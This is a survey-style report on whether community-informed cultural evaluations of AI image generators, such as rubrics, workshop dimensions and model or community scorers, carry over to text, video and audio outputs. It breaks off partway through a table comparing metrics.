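# Whether cultural evaluations of image generators carry over to text, video and audio

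## The question and the parts of a cultural evaluation

A text-to-image generator is an AI system that makes a still picture from a written request, called the prompt. For example, the prompt "a photo of a guide cane" produces a picture of one. Other systems respond to a prompt with text, video, speech, music or a mixture, such as a film clip with a soundtrack. The kind of thing a system produces is its output modality.

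Cultural representation is how an output portrays a community's people, objects, practices and meanings. A cultural evaluation judges, by a stated procedure, how good that portrayal is. The community need not be a nation. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) showed or described generated pictures of guide canes to blind and low-vision people in the UK. Blind people use guide canes to detect obstacles, but some of the canes in the pictures looked like walking sticks, which have a different handle, material and use. Participants explained that mostly sighted people use walking sticks. They found these pictures misleading, and were also disappointed that an object from the material culture of blindness had been replaced with somebody else's.

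Researchers need repeatable procedures to count failures like this one, compare generators and check whether the next version does better. They developed many of these procedures on still images. The same procedures may or may not work for a short story, a film clip, a voice or a song, and the answer may differ from one part of a procedure to the next.

### From a vague idea to a score

"Appropriateness" is a construct, an abstract quality that evaluators can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Political scientists have long had the same problem with democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides measurement into four levels, from most abstract to most concrete. The first is the background concept, which is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The second is the systematised concept, the one explicit definition a researcher chooses.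 The last two are the indicators, which are the scoring procedure, and the scores themselves.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied this scheme to generative AI. Three steps lead down through the levels. Systematisation turns the vague construct into an explicit definition, operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument that gives scores, and application uses the instrument on actual outputs. The paper also adds interrogation, which checks whether the instrument and its scores can be trusted.

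Keeping the steps apart helps distinguish two ways of disputing a score. Adcock and Collier give the example of Mexico before 2000 scoring 5 out of 10 on an index of democracy. A critic may mean that the index is a poor measure of democracy as its makers defined it, or that their definition is poor. Evidence that settles one complaint doesn't settle the other. Wallach and colleagues conclude that people without technical training can join the argument about the definition, as long as there is one. Often no definition exists. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, seem to have been built from a loose idea of a stereotype without first defining it, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

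Johnson and colleagues ask whether a given generated picture of a Kasavu saree is appropriate, and their question illustrates all three stages. The Kasavu saree is a handwoven off-white garment with a gold border, from the South Indian state of Kerala.

The team began with a loose idea, that a picture should fit and respect the community's values, norms and knowledge, and left it to eight people from Kerala to say what that required. From their discussions the team systematised "appropriate" as a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output. For the saree it has five yes-or-no entries:

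- The garment must not look like something else, such as a tablecloth, a curtain or a Kerala mundu (another traditional white garment).
- It must be off-white, with a woven gold border three to five inches wide.
- It must be of crisp cotton throughout.
- It must have no heavy embellishments.
- The picture must show the pleats and drape clearly.

A picture counts as appropriate only if it meets all five criteria. The label is the product *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ × *c*₄ × *c*₅, where each *c* is 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if it is missed. This rule is strict. If a generator met each criterion in four pictures out of five, and the misses were independent, only about a third of its pictures would pass (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The team also left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, a choice they describe as value-laden. Both decisions are part of the definition of appropriateness, so better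 scoring would not resolve objections to them.

Operationalisation then requires a person or a model to check each picture against the list. Johnson and colleagues had a team member and a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, separately mark every criterion. A model judge is a multimodal language model (one that takes in images or sound as well as text) that an evaluator uses to score another model's output.

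For the application, they made 50 pictures of the saree with five generators. The human marked 12% of them (six pictures) as appropriate, while the judge marked 21%, averaged over five runs. The pictures and the criteria were the same, so the gap comes entirely from the operationalisation. The two sets of labels agreed for 88% of the pictures, but a judge that rejected every picture would also have scored 88%, because the human rejected 44 of the 50. The judge agreed with the human on 87% of the pictures that the human passed and 88% of those that the human failed, so about half of the pictures the judge passed were ones the human had failed. The judge, GPT-4o, was no longer a new model when the study appeared, and a newer one might do better, but this would need to be tested.

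### Thin and thick evaluation

Each of the five saree criteria concerns something a person can try to check by looking. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an example of what such checks miss, which Geertz (1973) made a standard reference in anthropology with *The Interpretation of Cultures*. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend, a conspiratorial signal in a code they both know. The movements are identical, and the difference between them is vast but, in Geertz's word, "unphotographable". A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and may practise the parody at home in front of a mirror. A thin description is the same in every case, "rapidly contracting his right eyelids", while a thick description includes what the boy is doing, such as signalling, mocking or rehearsing the mockery.

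Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to generated pictures in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. A thin evaluation checks observable features against a reference. This works well for the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka, a single building with a particular shape. Sri Lankan participants could not get a generator to draw it correctly, and a person can see the mistake without knowing what the tower means to anybody. A thick evaluation judges social meaning, drawing on the knowledge and discussion of the people portrayed. In the team's workshops in South Asia, one Pakistani participant objected to a set of pictures because everyone in them had a beard. A check of each picture by itself would find nothing wrong, since a bearded Pakistani man is plausible. The objection was to the pattern, which participants connected with a Western stereotype.

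Qadri and colleagues object that researchers use thin instruments for thick constructs, but they do not want to abolish thin evaluation. One common thin instrument relies on an encoder, a pretrained model that turns an image, clip, recording or text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that a computer can measure how similar two items are. An evaluator might compare a generated picture with a reference photograph, or a clip with its prompt. According to *CultureVidBench* (2026), a test for text-to-video systems, such encoders mainly capture whether a clip roughly matches its prompt, whereas a cultural evaluation has to consider region-specific details and what is appropriate in a context.

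The saree rubric falls between thin and thick. It was developed through conversation among people from Kerala and reflects their wishes as well as their knowledge, but scoring a picture with it consists of five checks of visible features. It is uncertain how much thick knowledge can be turned into checks like these. When Qadri and colleagues asked participants why a picture was wrong, some struggled to explain and used phrases like "there's a vibe".

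Video and sound give an evaluator more to observe, but they don't by themselves make an evaluation thicker. In Ryle's example, one boy twitches and another winks, and a viewer could not tell the two apart from a film of the eyelids contracting. A longer clip might show the friend grinning back, which is useful evidence, but only to a viewer who knows the code.

### The open question

Qadri and colleagues studied only text-to-image systems. In their limitations section, they say they believe the work could also be relevant to text, video, audio and multimodal systems. They call it "an open question of precisely how such thick evaluations in other modalities" should proceed, "or how the approach ought to change, if so." The phrase "if so" leaves open the possibility that little has to change. They also offer a hypothesis for others to test, that thin evaluation suits some elements of representation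 and thick evaluation suits others.

The same paper notes that research on stereotyping and similar failures concentrated on language models and only later included images. The thick approach, however, with its workshops and particular categories, is based on images. Since the paper appeared, researchers have also built cultural tests for video, including *CultureScore* (2026) and *CultureVidBench*. *CultureVidBench* points out that cultural cues may appear in visible writing and audio as well as in the scene itself. A test designed for images has no criterion for sound.

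Wallach and colleagues argue that a measurement instrument with good evidence for its validity in one context may not be valid in another, and that its users have to examine its validity again in each new context. Context includes the purpose of the measurement and the population of cases it covers. A new output modality therefore seems to count as a new context, since film clips and photographs are different populations.

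### What "carry over" can mean

An evaluation can carry over to a new modality in one respect and fail to in another. The later sections therefore cover three questions separately throughout: whether the same construct still makes sense, whether the same procedure still works, and whether the scores are comparable. This is a working division made for this report, not a standard one from the literature.

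The construct still applies when the saree appears in a short story set in Kerala. A writer can get the garment wrong, or use it in a way that readers from Kerala dislike, so it makes sense to ask whether the story treats it appropriately.

A model judge will return an answer on each of the five criteria for any story, but that doesn't show that the procedure works. Most stories never mention the width of a border, so the judge needs a rule for whether to mark that criterion as met or missed. Johnson and colleagues faced a small version of this problem with another object from Kerala, a long racing boat called the Chundan Vallam. Their rubric counts the criteria about oarsmen as met when a picture shows no oarsmen, which is reasonable for a picture of an empty boat. If the same rule covered everything a story leaves out, it would pass almost any text that named the boat and said nothing more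 about it, while the opposite rule would fail nearly all such texts. Neither score would be a good measure of appropriateness.

Comparability is the most demanding of the three. If 12% of a generator's pictures pass and 30% of a language model's stories do, the language model is not necessarily better at portraying Kerala, because, as Adcock and Collier stress, the same score can have different meanings in different contexts. One of their examples shows that keeping the procedure fixed does not always solve this. In a five-country study of political participation, Nie, Powell and Prewitt found that party membership meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries but something else in the United States. To keep the scores comparable, they counted taking part in election campaigns there instead. Identical procedures are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for comparable scores,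 but the scores must measure the same construct.

Adcock and Collier also say that such tailoring is not always an improvement. Many scholars of democratisation deliberately apply one minimal definition everywhere because the formal procedures it covers matter to them in any setting. Similarly, an evaluator who only wants to know whether the Lotus Tower has the right outline could use one crude check for both photographs and video frames, and would probably lose little by it.

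The three senses apply to five parts of an evaluation. The dimensions are the qualities being judged, and choosing them is part of systematisation. The judges are the people or models who assign the marks. For one task, Wallach and colleagues list sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned and crowdworkers as candidates, who differ in knowledge and cost. The metrics are the rules that turn marks or embeddings into a score, such as the all-or-nothing product for the saree.

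Prompts deserve more attention than they get, because they determine which outputs exist to be judged. The four-level scheme traditionally leaves out this kind of sampling because social scientists often start from an already fixed set of cases, but generators have no such set. When Johnson and colleagues prepared pictures for their Indian workshops, simple prompts with an object's transliterated name produced pictures unrelated to the object, and the team had to revise the wording. A template that begins "a photo of" needs rewriting in any case before anyone can use it for a song.

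The remaining part, comparing scores, can fail even for still images. Human markers found that none of the 50 pictures of the Chundan Vallam met the whole rubric, so all five generators tied at zero. The model judge passed 17% of the same pictures.

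## What people judge in an image, and whether it applies to other outputs

An evaluator has to decide which qualities matter before scoring an output. Qadri and colleagues took their list of qualities from people whose cultures the pictures were supposed to show. At least two later studies of text have adapted that list, so it matters how the team arrived at it.

Thirty-seven people took part: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local research partners recruited them, seeking participants who differed in ways that matter in each country. Hinduism, for example, is a minority religion in Sri Lanka and Pakistan but not in India. The group was less varied in age and education, as 30 of the 37 were under 35 and 31 had at least an undergraduate education.

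Each participant first wrote prompts that combined a marker of identity with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the pictures and sent them to the participant, who commented alone on whether each one was a good representation of their cultural experience. The team deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. The participants then met in groups for about four hours, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. They discussed what they wanted from pictures of their cultures, reworked prompts with a generator over several turns, and talked about the results.

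Participants knew the subjects of the pictures well because they wrote their own prompts. The instructions may also have affected the findings, since people who ask for landmarks will notice when they are wrong.

The four researchers studied the transcripts and written comments using reflexive thematic analysis, which involves labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes that aren't fixed in advance. This is a good way to find out what kinds of judgement people make, but it doesn't measure how common each kind is, and the paper gives no counts.

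### The five dimensions

The analysis produced five dimensions. One is incorrectness, which concerns depictions of a specific real object, such as a building or landmark. It includes the complaints about the Lotus Tower.

Missingness is the absence of things that people expect to see and that give a place its identity. One Sri Lankan participant noticed that the pictures never showed post offices, railway stations, local food or beaches, although Sri Lanka is an island. Like the objection to the beards, this complaint was about the whole set, since no single picture has to contain a beach.

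Specificity is whether a picture shows the particular subculture or only a neighbouring or larger one. An Indian participant thought the saris in some pictures looked northern, which she associated with "mainstream India", and pointed out that a Marathi sari is a little different. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), an earlier South Asian study by Qadri and others, recorded cruder failures of this kind. Its participants got vaguely "Eastern" scenery when they asked for particular cities, and the generator could not render Rajwadi Holi, a regional celebration, at all.

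A picture is coherent if its parts fit together, given local norms and the period. A Pakistani participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at a press club, because women go there to protest and these looked as if they had come for a picnic. An Indian participant said nobody goes boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. Anachronisms also make a picture incoherent, such as head coverings that a participant remembered her mother and grandmother wearing but no longer sees in Punjabi villages.

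Connotation is what a picture suggests beyond what it shows, like the Western stereotype that participants saw in the row of bearded men. The man who pointed out the beards also complained that the pictures showed no women: "I don't know what they think of us." The Pakistani group disagreed about what would be better. When they discussed pictures of women in traditional clothes, one participant wanted the generator to represent the culture rather than a small minority of women. Another answered that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern society.

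The dimensions overlap. A Sri Lankan participant said that one new year picture showed Tamil clothes, lanterns that looked Chinese and no symbol of the Sinhalese new year. Qadri and colleagues give this as an example of incoherence, but the remark about clothes could also count as a specificity problem, and the absent symbol as missingness. Anyone who counts failures by dimension will need a rule for such cases.

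### Why a picture means more than it shows

The distinction between what a picture shows and what it suggests comes from media studies. In *The Work of Representation*, the cultural theorist Stuart Hall defines representation as the production of meaning through language, which includes any system of words, sounds, images or objects that people use as signs. He contrasts this with a "reflective" view, in which language mirrors a meaning that already exists in the world. An evaluator who compares a generated tower with a photograph takes something like the reflective view. That does little harm when the subject is a tower, but it works less well for a head covering, whose meaning depends on shared codes that change over time.

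Hall also gives a reason to expect problems when applying image evaluations to other modalities. A picture of a sheep resembles the animal, while only convention connects the word "sheep" with it. People can't easily use music to refer to particular things. An evaluator can therefore compare a picture with its subject, but has to work out what a sentence refers to before checking it, and may find that a melody doesn't refer to anything.

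In *Rhetoric of the Image* (collected in *Image-Music-Text*), Barthes (1977) finds three messages in a French advertisement for Panzani pasta. The photograph shows packets of pasta, a tin, tomatoes, onions and peppers spilling from a string bag. The linguistic message is the words on the labels and in the caption. The literal message, or denotation, is that these objects are there, and a viewer needs little more than ordinary perception to understand it. The symbolic message, or connotation, includes freshness, a trip to the market and what Barthes calls "Italianicity", which comes from the vegetables and the poster's yellow, green and red. Viewers take in the literal and symbolic messages together, and only the analyst separates them.

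Barthes adds that Italianicity is a French reading based on tourist stereotypes, and that an Italian would barely perceive it. This weakens the idea that the people portrayed are the best judges of connotation. A panel of Italians might find nothing wrong with the advertisement because they don't have the stereotype it relies on. The Pakistani participants could object to the beards because they knew both how Pakistanis look and how Western media portray Pakistan. The people portrayed know whether a picture is true to their lives, but some of them may not know how a foreign viewer will interpret it, so an evaluation of connotation should specify whose reading it measures.

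### Which dimensions a reference can settle

Qadri and colleagues hypothesize that thin methods suit incorrectness, because there is something to check the picture against, and that other dimensions need thick methods. They left this for others to test. They describe a gradient in which participants needed little cultural knowledge to judge whether a landmark was right and much more to judge coherence or connotation. But participants in their workshops also connected a wrong landmark with unequal power between the Global North and South, and a thin check would catch the error without capturing that part of the complaint.

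*JuICE* (2026), a test of model judges by researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, adapts the five dimensions to written stories, ideas and advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Forty-four native speakers marked errors and explained them in their own words, and a language model then sorted the errors into categories. Among the cultural categories, the team counts inaccuracy as thin and the other four as thick. One inaccurate answer mentioned a bachelor's degree in environmental science that an Indonesian university doesn't offer. In a connotation error, the scent of jasmine stood for peace, but Indonesian readers associate it with spirits and death.

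The team then measured how many of the validated errors each model judge found. Among the six best judges, the share ranged from 38% to 69% for inaccuracy, from 25% to 55% for connotation and from 19% to 31% for missingness. These figures fit the hypothesis but don't settle it, because a model judge reading an answer is different from a check against a reference, and even the best judge missed 31% of the inaccuracies. The categories are also uncertain, since people who sorted a sample of the errors agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

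An example in *JuICE* suggests that the dividing line may lie elsewhere. A text listed Indonesia's minority religions but left out Catholicism and Confucianism, and *JuICE* counts this as missingness, and so as a thick error. The Indonesian government recognises six religions, so anyone with the official list could catch this omission without knowing much about Indonesian life.

Connotation can also be judged against a reference. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2025) tested whether language models could explain cultural norms. For the questions on connotation, it used existing descriptions of what each cultural symbol means, so a judge could compare a model's explanation with them. Three trained annotators agreed more closely on connotation than on any other quality of the explanations. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree completely, was 0.79 for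 connotation and 0.65 for specificity.

A better question, then, may be whether somebody has already done the thick work and written down the answer. If so, a fairly thin check can follow, as with the saree rubric. But the check will only cover meanings that somebody thought to record, and people objected to the beards when they looked at particular pictures.

### One festival in four forms

An exchange in the Pakistani workshop about Nauroz, the new year festival at the start of spring, offers a test case for applying the dimensions to other outputs. A participant from Skardu, in the mountainous north, described ten-day celebrations and egg contests, in which the person whose egg breaks loses. A participant from Gilgit, in the same region, described gatherings with sports, and music on instruments such as the tambourine and the rubab, a kind of lute. A third participant had never heard of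 Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi.

Suppose somebody asks for Nauroz in Skardu and Nauroz in Gilgit, each as a still image, a paragraph, a silent clip and a sound recording. Nobody has run this comparison, so the failures in the table are invented and what follows is analysis.

| Dimension | Still image | Paragraph | Silent clip | Recording | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A rubab with a guitar's body | A sentence that calls the rubab a flute | An egg contest that the broken egg wins | A guitar under the title "rubab" | Photographs, dictionaries, footage, recordings |
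| Missingness | No eggs in any picture of Skardu | A Gilgit celebration with no guests | No instruments at any Gilgit gathering | No music in any Gilgit recording | None until local people list what they expect |
| Specificity | The same generic party for both towns | A claim that all Pakistanis hold egg contests | The same generic dance for both towns | Punjabi voices in both towns | Partial: local languages and instruments |
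| Coherence | Chinese lanterns above the eggs | Guests who wish each other a merry Christmas | Players who mourn when they win | A funeral lament amid the cheering | Local norms, mostly unwritten |
| Connotation | Rags and sepia light | "They still cling to their old games" | Slow motion that makes the players look quaint | Stock "Eastern" film music | None that holds for every audience |

Incorrectness changes most between the columns. Qadri and colleagues define it for things with one physical counterpart, but rubabs and egg contests vary, so the reference has to be a range of acceptable examples instead of one photograph. A picture of a rubab has to show some shape, which can be wrong, while a paragraph can mention a rubab without describing how it looks.

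A still picture of two people knocking eggs together doesn't show who will win, but a video clip can get a rule of the game wrong by showing the wrong person celebrating. An audio recording contains only a crack and a cheer, and without a title a listener might not think of eggs at all. Barthes describes how a caption helps viewers choose among a photograph's possible meanings, and a title would do the same for the recording. The evaluator should decide whether judges see the title or the prompt, because without either there may be no claim to check.

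Whether something counts as missing depends on what the medium can convey. A silent clip can be criticised for showing no musicians but not for having no music, and it would make little sense to criticise an audio recording for having no eggs. The ten days of celebration are easy to mention in a paragraph and very hard to show in one picture. A detail left out of a paragraph, like the saree's border in a story, is weaker evidence of a failure than the same detail left out of a set of pictures. For video, *CultureVidBench* judges sound only in scenes where cultural sound is expected, such as weddings and concerts. Somebody still has to decide what to expect. The workshop suggests that people from Skardu and Gilgit would decide differently, and the participant who had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore might not know what to expect.

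The same exchange is also a poor reference for specificity, because it contains only one person's description of each town. The participant from Gilgit called the celebrations there very different, but never said that nobody in Gilgit plays with eggs. An evaluator who turned the exchange into a rule (eggs for Skardu, music for Gilgit) would fail outputs that people in both towns might accept. Specificity may be easier to judge in sound than in still pictures. The Skardu participant speaks Balti and the Gilgit participant speaks Burushaski, so a listener who knows the languages could tell from background voices where a recording was made.

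Coherence can fail in more ways in the clip, because people do things in order and with particular gestures. *CultureScore* scores behaviour in video separately from identity and context. Evidence of connotation is easiest to find in the paragraph, where a reader can underline "still cling to" and explain what is wrong with it. The same condescension may come from the light in a picture or the choice of melody in a recording, which makes it harder for judges to say what they object to and harder to include in a checklist. Music rarely refers to particular things, so an evaluator may have little besides connotation to judge in an instrumental recording.

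All five questions can be asked of each kind of output, then, but the same evidence won't answer them.

### Three countries and one medium

The list comes from 37 South Asians looking at still pictures, so it may apply only to still pictures of South Asia. Participants had no chance to complain about an accent or a rhythm. Qadri and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise to other places. They aim for transferability, a common goal in interpretive research, which means describing a setting in enough detail for others to judge whether the findings fit a different one. Whether the list fits elsewhere is therefore an empirical question, and two studies that built their own lists from participants' comments help to answer it.

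Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, changed the medium but stayed in South Asia. Nine people in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys, all from one academic institution in India, read stories that GPT-4 had written about people from their own regions. Their comments led to seven categories of error. Four are close to the earlier dimensions:

- Factual errors resemble incorrectness. One story mentioned a market in Guntur that doesn't exist.
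- Unlikely scenarios resemble incoherence. In one, somebody played the dhol, a drum, at a school's morning assembly.
- Oversimplification resembles a lack of specificity. A story set in Kolkata used the general term "rangoli" for a decoration that people there call "alpana".
- Clichés overlap with connotation. One participant remarked that South Indians do drink coffee, but not always the filter coffee of the stereotype.

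The other three categories are cultural inaccuracy, logical errors and linguistic errors, such as a story that called an aunt "phuphaji", which means the husband of a father's sister. The taxonomy has no category for missingness. Readers may not have minded omissions, or the method may have missed them, because the researchers asked people to highlight faulty passages and missing content can't be highlighted.

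*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) examined a different region and medium. Nineteen people from five African communities (Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana) judged four-part stories about everyday life with diabetes, then explained their judgements in 15 focus groups. Each part of a story was a short paragraph with a picture. The team identified eight ways the stories went wrong. Omission is close to missingness, and stereotyping is close to connotation. Substitution, in which another community's customs replace the right ones, is mostly a failure of specificity. For example, people from three communities separately objected to sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own communities. Norm violation resembles incoherence, as when a character wore a hat in hospital, which a Xichangana participant considered disrespectful.

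Some of the eight have no obvious place among the five dimensions. The Xichangana stories, set in Mozambique, were in fluent Portuguese, but a participant noticed a use of the gerund typical of Brazilians. The researchers call this register conflation, meaning the wrong variety of a language, tone or form of address. It could count as a lack of specificity, but a judge who looks only at what a story describes, and not at its wording, would miss it. Text and picture could also contradict each other, which can't happen in an output with only one channel.

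Different communities raised similar complaints about different media, which gives some support for transferability. This is not independent confirmation, because both projects used focus groups and thematic analysis, as Qadri and colleagues did, and the two projects share a co-author, Aditya Vashistha. Researchers with similar training may group complaints in similar ways. The new dimensions seem more informative, because they come from things that a silent picture doesn't have, such as a dialect or a second channel. So listeners who judged speech or music without a ready-made list might well add other dimensions.

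A dimension can keep its name but change its meaning. Vo and Koyejo also score "coherence", but they mean whether a model's explanation is logically structured and brings together the person, the situation and the norm. Qadri's participants did not apply this test when they objected to boats at a gurdwara. Missingness becomes "coverage", or how much of a written rule the explanation includes. Both are reasonable measures of an explanation, but high scores on them don't show that a language model can portray a festival without leaving out what people there would expect to find.

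## Community members as judges: workshops, rubrics and trained scorers

People whose culture appears in an output can judge it themselves in workshops, write a rubric for others to apply, or rate enough examples to train a model that imitates their judgments. Researchers have tried all three on still images. Workshops have to be repeated for every new generator, while a trained model can score thousands of images overnight, but without anyone from the community looking at them.

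### Ratings followed by a discussion

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, originally meant to build a benchmark. From 27 earlier studies they compiled a list of cultural elements, such as cuisine, clothing and mythical figures, and in spring 2025 they showed it to 34 people in three online workshops. The participants added items to the list, including gait and tribal marks. But several, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test, and the team dropped the benchmark in favour of a procedure with six steps:

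1. Evaluators write a short statement about who they are, including their age and cultural membership.
2. The group fixes its prompts, such as "Generate an image of a birthday party in [country]".
3. Before seeing any pictures, evaluators write down what they expect and what should not appear.
4. They generate at least three images for each prompt.
5. They score every image in a spreadsheet.
6. They discuss the results together.

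Evaluators use the spreadsheet to rate, on a five-point scale, how well the image matches the prompt, how true to life it is and whether its elements make sense together. They then answer questions about stereotypes and demeaning connotations, and finally about their own satisfaction and emotional reaction.

The team tried the procedure on eight countries. It ran 13 prompts three times per country on Google's Gemini, which produced 312 images. Team members judged the images of their own countries, along with 16 outside evaluators. The whole project involved 59 people from 19 countries.

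Evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the images and found about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every image, so a count of stereotypes alone would have ranked Switzerland worst, but they found none of the images demeaning. In the discussion they explained that the images showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. Ugandan evaluators called 60% of their images demeaning. They objected to grass-thatched huts and rural poverty, which appeared even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala, and one feared that such images would keep tourists away.

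The discussions sometimes contradicted the ratings. Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional ratings to pictures of families, but in discussion they described a build-up of "microaggressions" because so many of the families were drinking. The group had laughed at the pictures, which may explain the positive ratings.

Agreement within groups varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the seven questions, ranged from 0.53 in the Pakistani group to −0.06 in the Nigerian one, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Groups had only about three members, so these figures are unstable. The Swiss average of 0.29 is also misleading because it includes perfect scores on two questions, about stereotypes and demeaning content, that everyone answered identically for every image. Without those two scores, the average is about 0.01. The Swiss members agreed less than chance would predict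 on coherence because, as their discussion showed, the one German-speaking member marked down pictures with Bavarian lederhosen, which the French speakers had accepted as Swiss.

Most of this procedure would work for video clips and sound recordings. Recruitment, personal statements, written expectations and group discussion don't depend on pictures, and the spreadsheet questions need little change beyond replacing the word for the medium. The procedure has no exemplars or trained weights to replace. The prompts need more work, since a landmark or a breakfast is a poor subject for a sound recording. One existing prompt, a young person greeting an old one, might work better as a video clip than as a picture.

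Songs would be harder to compare than images because an evaluator can look at three pictures side by side but has to play three songs in turn and remember them. Each country's set contained 39 images, and 39 three-minute songs would take almost two hours to hear once. A team could save time by generating one song per prompt, but it would then miss faults that only show up across a set, such as the row of bearded men.

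Fixed prompts also limit what evaluators can discover. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) asked 21 people with various disabilities, health conditions and access needs to write and edit their own prompts, as they might in everyday use. This method would work with any system that takes a written request, but results are harder to compare when each person uses different prompts.

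### Rubrics written from workshops

The saree checklist is one of six rubrics that Johnson and colleagues made, each for a single object. Ten blind or low-vision people in the UK discussed guide canes and braille notetakers, electronic devices for writing and reading braille notes. Eight people from Kerala discussed the saree and the racing boat. Nine from neighbouring Tamil Nadu discussed the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a two-headed drum. In online sessions of about an hour, participants said whether each picture could be shown to the public and why, then listed what a good picture must contain.

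The UK sessions already involved a change of modality, because blind participants judged pictures largely through text. Each came with a partner they knew, usually a sighted friend or relative, and the facilitator read out a description of every picture. A blind member of the team had written a template to keep the descriptions consistent, covering features such as shape, material and colour. This worked well enough to produce a rubric, but it narrowed the discussion to the objects themselves, since the pictures showed them in isolation and the descriptions left out any background. Indian participants, who saw busier pictures for themselves, often commented on the whole scene. Blind participants could judge a recording without a description, but deaf participants judging a film's soundtrack might need one, and whoever wrote it would partly decide what they could object to.

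The team kept the five to ten features of each object that participants in the discussions considered most essential. Participants disagreed about red reflective tape on a guide cane, for example, so the team left it out of the rubric. The rubric also leaves out some preferences that participants shared. Blind participants consistently preferred notetakers with braille keyboards, which emphasise tactile culture, but the rubric accepts ordinary QWERTY keyboards too.

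The researchers checked the rubrics by applying them to the 84 workshop pictures. The resulting labels matched the participants' majority view for over 80% of the pictures. This is weak evidence, because the same pictures had shaped the rubrics. Participants had disagreed on a third of the pictures, so no single label for those pictures could have matched everyone's view.

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, so the team asked GPT-4o for one per object. Its saree rubric was close to the community's, although it allowed silk, which participants had ruled out. Others contained serious mistakes. The notetaker rubric required a screen for visual feedback, which is useless to a blind reader. The cane rubric required a red band, but participants explained that red bands often signal that the user is deafblind. The drum rubric left out the black circular membrane in the middle of each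 drumhead, which gives the Mridangam its tone. A newer model might get these facts right, but researchers would still have to ask blind people which keyboard they want shown. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing a model's draft to community members first and holding full workshops if the members find many problems. This would also be an easy first step for a new modality.

GPT-4o was no more reliable as a judge. It agreed with the human marker more than 80% of the time on 44% of the 48 criteria across the six rubrics, and less than half the time on 10% of them. It judged colour well but shape, arrangement and material poorly. GPT-4o found valid braille in 66% of the notetaker pictures, while the human marker found it in 10%. It recognised only about one in nine of the deformed canes.

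Human scoring was another source of error. A team member who had not attended the workshops also scored the pictures, and for guide canes this person's final labels matched the facilitator's only 64% of the time, compared with 84% for the model judge. One problem was the wording of the rubrics. The saree rubric forbids "heavy embellishments", which the colleague took to mean any decoration. The facilitator remembered that participants accepted a decorated border, but this was not in the rubric. The two agreed on that criterion for 58% of the pictures.

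A team evaluating video could recruit in the same way, ask the same workshop questions and keep many of the criteria. It would need new criteria for movement and a rule about time, such as whether the tip of the cane has to be visible in every frame or only once. It would also have to test the judge again on clips.

Sound recordings would require a new list of criteria. Of the six objects, the Mridangam is the obvious one to record, but its nine criteria concern things like wood, skin, straps and the drum's position, which a listener can't check directly. The reasons behind the criteria are more useful. Participants explained that the leather straps are for tuning and that the membrane matters because it affects the drum's timbre. A workshop on recordings could start from these reasons and ask what a badly tuned Mridangam sounds like. A team that expects to move to another modality should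 therefore keep participants' reasons along with the finished checklist.

### A model trained on one community's ratings

In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) started from photographs instead of written criteria. They worked for three months with two Kenyan organisations, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and an American organisation for people with dwarfism. They chose to work with organisations because these have a defined membership and established ways of settling disagreements, and because blind people in Kenya and the United States may use different devices and want to show the world different things.

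Each organisation assembled a Community Library of 400 photographs that show its members as they wish to appear. The photographs are grouped under themes such as education and employment. Each has a detailed text prompt, tags for important elements and boxes marking where those elements are.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) used these libraries to build automatic judges. For each community, the team ran 100 prompts from the library through three image generators of differing quality, producing 300 pictures. The team removed offensive pictures, such as one of a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf, and a designated community lead rated the rest from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The team then fine-tuned a separate model for each community, called a Community Scorer, to predict the lead's rating from a picture and its prompt. Each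 scorer was based on Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, a small multimodal model.

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts per community, and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures. Kendall's tau measures how closely a metric's ranking of the pictures matches a lead's. If *C* is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties, τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*). A tau of 0.50 means that the rankings agree on about three pairs in four, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on about half, as expected by chance.

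| Metric | What it measures | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between picture and prompt, from an encoder | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | People's general preferences among images | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| VQ2 | Match with the prompt, from questions and answers | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE | Cultural relevance, using retrieved information | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
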